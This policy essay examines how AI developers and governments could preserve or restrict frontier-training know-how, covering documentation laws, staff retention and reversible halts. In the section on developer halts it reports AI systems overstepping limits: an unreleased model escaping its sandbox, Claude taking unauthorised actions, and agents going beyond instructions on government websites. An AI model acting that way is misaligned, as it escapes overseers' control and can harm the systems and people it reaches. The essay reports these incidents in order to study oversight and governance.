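The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to regulators on request. It must cover the model's architecture, the training methods, where the data came from and how it was filtered, the computing power used, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

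The reasons for decisions would be especially useful to a new team, but the developer doesn't have to write much about them. The code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a standard form with a suggested length of about 400 words for the training process and 200 for why the developer made its main choices. By comparison, Meta's logbook for OPT-175B fills 114 pages. A new team with only the form would know roughly what the old team had built, but wouldn't have the code, the data or any record of what went wrong.

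Developers that sign the code also agree to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, long enough to be useful after a lengthy halt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither has promised to use the form. The Act's duties still apply to both companies.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both centre on publishing and following a safety framework, as do several other US state measures compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A safety framework explains how a company tests for dangerous abilities and protects its model weights, but it gives little help to someone trying to train the model again.

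The two laws also require companies to report serious incidents. When both were still bills, Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that reportable incidents would include unauthorised access to a model's weights. California's final law counts such access only if it leads to death or injury. A company that lost the only copy of its weights in a fire would not have to report the loss.

The version of the New York bill that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. A new team could have used those records to check whether its rebuilt model was as good as the lost one. Meta's team struggled to make that comparison when it copied GPT-3. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

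Voluntary standards deal with staff more directly. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, requires a company to identify the knowledge its operations need and keep it available, and its notes mention staff turnover as a reason. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, includes a measure for documenting the people and skills a company uses to develop and run a system. Anthropic announced its certification under this standard in January 2025.

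*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that this standard and a related one were written mainly for narrow AI, meaning systems with one limited purpose. An auditor might accept a list of job titles and qualifications, even though it wouldn't show who could fix a failing training run.

### Rules for banks and investors

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to plan for the loss of a technology supplier. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm needs a documented and tested plan for moving the work to another supplier or doing it itself. The contract must also include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service.

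Suppose a European bank had been using Fable 5 to check payments for fraud when Anthropic disabled it in June 2026. If the bank had already tested a rival's model, it might have switched within days. The transition period wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic couldn't lawfully keep serving the bank. The exit plan would have shortened the bank's recovery without bringing Fable 5 back any sooner. The plan would have worked less well if many banks had chosen the same rival, which might not have had enough chips to serve them all.

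The EU also supervises some technology suppliers directly. Its first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 mainly develops AI models. If supervisors added an AI developer, they could examine how it would keep operating after losing key staff.

American securities rules are meant to inform investors. A company selling shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business, and it can cover dependence on key staff in a general paragraph. Another rule requires a company going public to name non-executives, such as research scientists, who are expected to make significant contributions. A listed company must also announce the departure of its chief executive and certain other senior officers within four business days.

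None of these rules requires a company to reveal how many people could replace the person it names. If the only engineer able to keep a training run stable resigned, and she was not in senior management, the company would have to announce it only if the loss was important enough to fall under its general reporting duties. Fuller disclosure would help investors judge the risk but could also help rivals recruit.

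### Evaluators inside the companies

Three bills before the US Congress in late 2026 would give outsiders more access to frontier developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would assign the checking to independent organisations. The SI Force, a White House body, gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

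*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, based on how the US government supervises large banks and nuclear plants. Federal examiners would have full access to a company's facilities and models and would review its safeguards while it built each model. They would stay out of business decisions, which might include how many people the company trains for each job.

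These evaluators would become a second group with inside knowledge, but they would learn to test a model rather than train one. The laser study suggests that an evaluator who had watched a training run for months without doing the work might still be unable to lead the next one. But after a loss, they would still have their tests and old results, so they could judge whether a rebuilt model was equivalent to the original.

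They would also add to the risk of a leak, as extra holders do, and some may later take jobs at rival companies.

The SAFE AI Act could affect know-how more through its limits on automation. The regulator could require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which might keep more people in practice with work that AI systems would otherwise take over. But supervising an AI system is different from doing the job, so the effect would depend on what the regulator counted as oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. By then, a company could have handed much more of its work to AI.

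A bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would give a rebuilding team much more material. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data, weights and architectural details on request, or pay at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If the department kept complete copies, the team could use them even if the company lost all of its own. But the bill covers materials needed for evaluation, which might not include failed experiments, and the department would hold secrets from every developer in one place.

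### Laws that affect where experts can work

Trade secret law distinguishes between information and skill. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can order a former employee not to use a secret training method, but it can't stop them from taking a new job. It can restrict their work there only on evidence that they threaten to misuse secrets, not merely because of what they know. The EU's equivalent law protects employees' freedom to use skills they gained honestly at work. A company that has lost its team can therefore hire a rival's engineers for their skills but can't lawfully ask them for the rival's secret training methods.

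To keep this protection, a company must take reasonable steps to keep its methods secret. It can still share a method with a large team if everyone signs a confidentiality agreement and the company controls access. The secrecy requirement therefore doesn't prevent a company from training many spare holders, though a cautious lawyer might advise against it.

A non-compete clause goes further and stops someone from working for a competitor. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce nearly all such clauses. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them nationwide in 2024, but a court blocked the ban and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025. China allows them to last up to two years for senior staff and others with access to secrets, if the employer pays compensation.

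Non-competes help a company keep its experts but make it harder to replace those it loses. An expert who sits out a year between jobs also gets out of practice. In California, where non-competes are generally void, a laboratory can quickly lose an engineer to a rival, but it can hire the rival's engineers just as quickly, which is a considerable advantage in a recovery.

Since the start of 2026, China has also limited foreign trips by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Bloomberg. By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to go abroad, even briefly. Officials had grown more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the Chinese-founded AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing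 later made Meta undo.

On 15 September, China introduced wider rules that allow exit bans on people it considers a danger to "industrial or technological security" (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The rules also cover people who break technology export controls. *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* (Pandey, 2026) reports that analysts were concerned about how broad the rules were.

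These limits keep specialists in China but not at any one company, so a Chinese laboratory that lost its team could still recruit from other Chinese laboratories, while a foreign laboratory could recruit fewer of them. The limits may also backfire, since Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists might leave China early in their careers, before the restrictions applied to them.

Restrictions on movement also reduce contact between people who stay in their jobs. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, a researcher at the Singaporean institute RSIS, as saying that "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning knowledge that people have but haven't written down. Li expected famous researchers and founders to find ways across borders, while students and mid-career engineers would move less. That would matter for recovery because a laboratory would train these students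 and engineers to be the next people with that knowledge.

### Could a government run the recovery?

A government might want to take over a recovery if an important AI company collapsed or if it no longer trusted the company's managers. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department consider options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. Ownership would give the government the weights, code and data, but the government would still need people who could use them.

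Few of those people work outside the companies. According to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and academics who stay rely on companies for computing power. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay by Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026), describes colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas for AI companies, where staff use models months before the public can. A government team recruited from universities would have to learn both how the companies now work and how to repair a particular system.

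Some governments have experience that would help them operate a cluster or judge a finished model. American national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models. As far as is publicly known, neither the laboratories nor the institute has trained a frontier language model.

Oversight also depends on expertise that is still developing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework relies on severe-risk evaluations and outside audits whose methods don't yet exist. A draft federal law from the summer of 2026 would allow $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI centre, according to LawAI. At the average pay of top engineers at big technology firms, that would cover about 185 people and leave nothing for computers. The centre could hire more people at civil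 service salaries, which are much lower, but it might not attract those it needed most.

Bank regulators have a more practical approach to taking over a specialised company. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which takes charge of failed American banks, adopted a rule in 2024 that requires large banks to identify the staff the FDIC would need and suggest how to retain them. An AI regulator could require something similar for each critical task. Staff might still refuse to work under new management, as most of OpenAI's employees threatened to in November 2023.

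## Should a deliberate halt in AI development be easy to reverse?

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed part of their training twice. Both kept their weights, code and teams, so they could start again quickly. Some advocates of a much longer halt want restarting to be difficult, and scarce know-how could help them. If the few people who can train a frontier model stop doing it, anyone who breaks an agreement to halt will need longer to train one. But a government that had ordered a halt by mistake would also need longer to restart development.

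### What the developers stopped

OpenAI was the first to halt, in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed computing environment for testing. The company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Anthropic soon followed, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported on 1 September in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic's pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training code rewards good results.

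OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Three days later it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

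OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access for frontier models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The halt had also covered internal use of the company's most advanced models, so for about a week its engineers had to work without their best AI systems, much as they would in a recovery drill, though they presumably still had older ones. Three weeks after the restart, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. A company that restarts quickly may do so before it has found all the weaknesses that made it stop.

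Anthropic's second halt postponed the pretraining of its next model while its other research continued. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment.

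Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later training anyway. Another commenter replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, a whistleblower would expose it.

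The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the true figure is probably slightly higher. The delay is short because research didn't stop, so Anthropic can use the six weeks to find better methods for the run.

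Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, an experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Keeping up this wait throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

None of these halts threatened anyone's know-how. At the rate of forgetting Benkard measured at Lockheed, a team that stopped work completely for six weeks would lose about 6% of its experience, and its next project would need less than 2% more labour. Anthropic may even end up with more people who can do safety tasks, because engineers who had specialised in training models are now learning to make them safe.

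### The case for a slow restart

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it soon. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) recommend that governments prepare an "off switch", the laws, institutions and technical controls needed to stop frontier AI worldwide. The halt could last for years, decades or centuries. Governments would lift it only once they had justified confidence that advanced AI wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

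Barnett and Scher use "breakout time" to mean how long a party would need to do something the agreement forbids. For a country that trained frontier models before the halt, breakout time is roughly the same as recovery time. If the country needs two years to assemble a capable team, other governments have two years to notice and respond, but they may have only a few months if it kept its team.

The main way to enforce a halt is to control chips, because inspectors can find and count them. But this control weakens as researchers learn to train equally good models with less computing power. A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Grok-3 was the first model to exceed 10²⁶, a hundred times that limit. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months. If that continues, a developer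 could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations while staying within the treaty's limit after about four and a half years.

The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. If this ban lengthened the halving time from eight months to two years, the same limit would prevent that level of performance for about 13 years. The ban might not have to slow research that much by itself, because improving methods takes experiments, and a halt would already restrict the chips needed to run them. Barnett and Scher leave open how much that restriction would slow research.

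They also consider keeping algorithmic secrets out of publications and steering experts away from dangerous work. Their example is the effort to keep former Soviet scientists away from nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, the United States and other governments paid many of these scientists to do civilian research.

A similar offer to a thousand AI researchers, at the average pay of top engineers at big technology firms, would cost $540 million a year. The most sought-after researchers earn far more, so the real bill would be higher, but a group of rich governments could pay it. The researchers would lose their know-how only as they got out of practice.

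One objection is that too much of the know-how is already public. The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented depends on experienced designers having nobody to teach. But AI researchers could still train small models under the draft treaty, and anyone can read the code and records of projects such as Marin. Even so, a ban could slow the discovery of new methods, which might keep the limit on chips useful for longer.

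Advocates of a slowdown also disagree about secrecy. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. This would probably give more people the know-how to restart, but it would also make secret work harder to hide. Barnett and Scher also see this last effect as a benefit, and ask whether strict security at AI companies might stop countries from checking on each other.

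### The case for a quick restart

People depend on AI services, and the harm from losing them grows with the length of an outage. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, customers could use its other models or a rival's. A halt that switched off every company's models would leave them without an alternative.

However, this is mainly a reason to keep existing models running, which takes different skills from training new ones. MIRI's draft would let people keep using current AI systems that are safe. Under such a halt, the know-how for frontier training might fade with little immediate harm to users. The main drawback would be that the benefits of better models, such as new medical treatments, would arrive later.

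A halt can also be a mistake. The evidence of danger may turn out to be wrong, or a government may misunderstand a test result. A government that weighs the risks will order a halt if:

chance that the danger is real × harm the halt would prevent > cost of the halt

Suppose a possible danger from AI, if real, would do 100 times as much harm as a short halt that developers can easily undo. The government should then order the halt if there is at least a 1% chance that the danger is real. If developers disband their teams during the halt and this makes it ten times as harmful, the government should wait until the chance reaches 10%. By then it may be too late, so a halt that is easy to reverse could prevent more harm because governments would be willing to use it sooner.

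A halt that is easy to reverse is also more tempting to end early. Suppose a safety problem takes two years to fix, and each quarter there is a 20% chance that the government gives in to pressure to restart. The halt has a 17% chance of lasting the full two years. If restarting is slow and expensive enough to lower the quarterly chance of giving in to 5%, the halt's chance of lasting two years rises to 66%.

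Barnett and Scher say a halt would have to be stronger than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to survive changes in domestic politics. Under that deal, Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into storage and kept its engineers. The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium closer to weapons grade than before the deal. Iran could abandon the limits more readily because they were easy to reverse, but that may also be why it accepted them. A deal that required Iran to lose its experts would have been much harder to negotiate.

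AI companies and governments would be reluctant to disband their expert teams. Suppose two countries agree to a halt, and one disbands its teams while the other gives them harmless work. If the agreement collapses and the first country needs two years to restart but the second needs only six months, the second gains an 18-month lead. Inspectors can't measure what engineers still remember the way they can count chips in a data centre. Each country therefore has a reason to keep its teams together, whatever it promises.

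In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes even a temporary stop to AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international deal. If China seems determined to race, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing. That fallback works only if the first pause is easy to reverse, because an American developer that had lost its team couldn't choose how fast to resume.

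### Which knowledge should survive?

Governments need not treat every skill the same way during a halt. The skills for making models safe and testing them may be the hardest to do without. Barnett and Scher expect that learning how to build advanced AI safely will take years or decades of focused work. If safety researchers take other jobs during the halt and nobody replaces them, governments may never have good enough grounds to lift it.

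Safety know-how could also fade without anyone noticing. Poor scores or a jump in the loss would show a team that it had forgotten how to train a model, but if it had forgotten how to test for deception, it might find none and not realize that its tests were failing. When work resumed, better chips and old training records could help developers produce capable models before they had relearned how to spot dangerous ones.

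Suppose it takes 18 months to recover the ability to train a frontier model but three years to recover the ability to evaluate one. A company under pressure to sell its new model would have a powerful system for 18 months before anyone could test it properly. Regulators could prevent this by allowing large training runs only after evaluators had shown they could still find known faults in old models. This test would require keeping those models and the original test results, which some developers already do.

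Evaluators could practise on existing models throughout a halt. This would maintain some of their skills but wouldn't prepare them for faults that appear only in more capable systems. Safety know-how is also hard to preserve without preserving some training know-how. The engineers Anthropic reassigned are useful for alignment partly because they understand how training shapes a model.

Barnett and Scher raise the option of exempting a single secure, closely monitored project from the halt, perhaps one run by many countries, as the physics laboratory CERN is. Its staff would keep both sets of skills in use. But if politics or an accident closed the project, the world could lose most of its active experts at once. Whoever controlled it would also have great power, a danger that Barnett and Scher acknowledge.

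The case for restricting knowledge is strongest for secret methods that make training much cheaper. A service company doesn't need these methods to run old models, and evaluators can do most of their work without them. Stealing them would also shorten a cheater's breakout time more than stealing almost anything else.

Governments could also make restarting hard by requiring permission for large training runs, instead of letting people forget how to do them. Barnett and Scher mention chips that would run only workloads with an approved digital signature. If several countries each held part of the signing key, as in Shamir's method for splitting a secret, no single country could authorise a large training run. The experts could stay in practice on small models, and if the halt proved a mistake, the countries could end it by agreeing to sign.

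Enforcing a halt through chip controls looks better than relying on forgetting, because it would delay a country that wants to cheat without delaying everyone after a joint decision to restart. But developers would have to build the controls into the chips, and the approach would work only if nobody found a way around them. Older chips would also remain a problem. Limits on research would therefore be a useful second barrier.

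### Can staff force a halt by leaving?

If a company depends on a few experts, those experts might be able to stop it. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers published a letter. *Pacing the Frontier* said that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 people signed it, asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

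Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers included Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders and Jain of OpenAI, and that Anthropic endorsed the letter. Critics called it naive about China, or an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour. They also objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The best answer to that objection is that a company that stops alone may only fall behind, so its staff can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone.

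Signing a request puts much less pressure on an employer than threatening to leave. When more than 700 OpenAI employees made that threat in November 2023, the board gave in within days. If a company has four people who can do each of 50 critical tasks, losing a fifth of them at random leaves about an 8% chance that at least one task has nobody left who can do it. Losing half of them raises that chance to about 96%. A small protest will therefore probably not stop the work, but a large one almost certainly will, at least until the company hires replacements.

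The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Because he left alone, his resignation may have mattered far more as a public warning than as a loss of know-how. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called for more departures in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

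The usual objection to resigning to slow AI development is that replacements will care less about safety. If only the most worried employees leave, the company keeps the people most comfortable with its plans. It may also lose its best evaluators while the pretraining team stays intact, which could make development more dangerous. Persuading one of the few people who can rescue a failing training run to leave would probably delay the next model more than these resignations would.

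Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, makes a similar argument about whole companies. Suppose Anthropic thinks that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only a 60% chance if another company does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. But these figures omit Anthropic's effect on its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic encourages others to race too. If everyone would slow down when Anthropic left the race, the 60% figure is too low.

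Safety-minded employees can make the same reply about themselves. Staying helps only if managers listen to them, and their reputation may help the company recruit cautious people who would otherwise work elsewhere. Those who leave can also join an independent evaluator or a government institute, where their safety knowledge can benefit more than one developer. They would lose access to the company's newest models unless they returned as the embedded evaluators that Amodei and several members of Congress want.

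Refusing a job may also influence a company. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Amodei competes for the same people, so he has reason to think well of this method, and Mowshowitz worries that some candidates cite a practice only to fit in at Anthropic. But if Amodei is right, people who leave or decline a job over safety should say so, because an employer that doesn't know why it is losing scarce experts may just offer the next ones more money.
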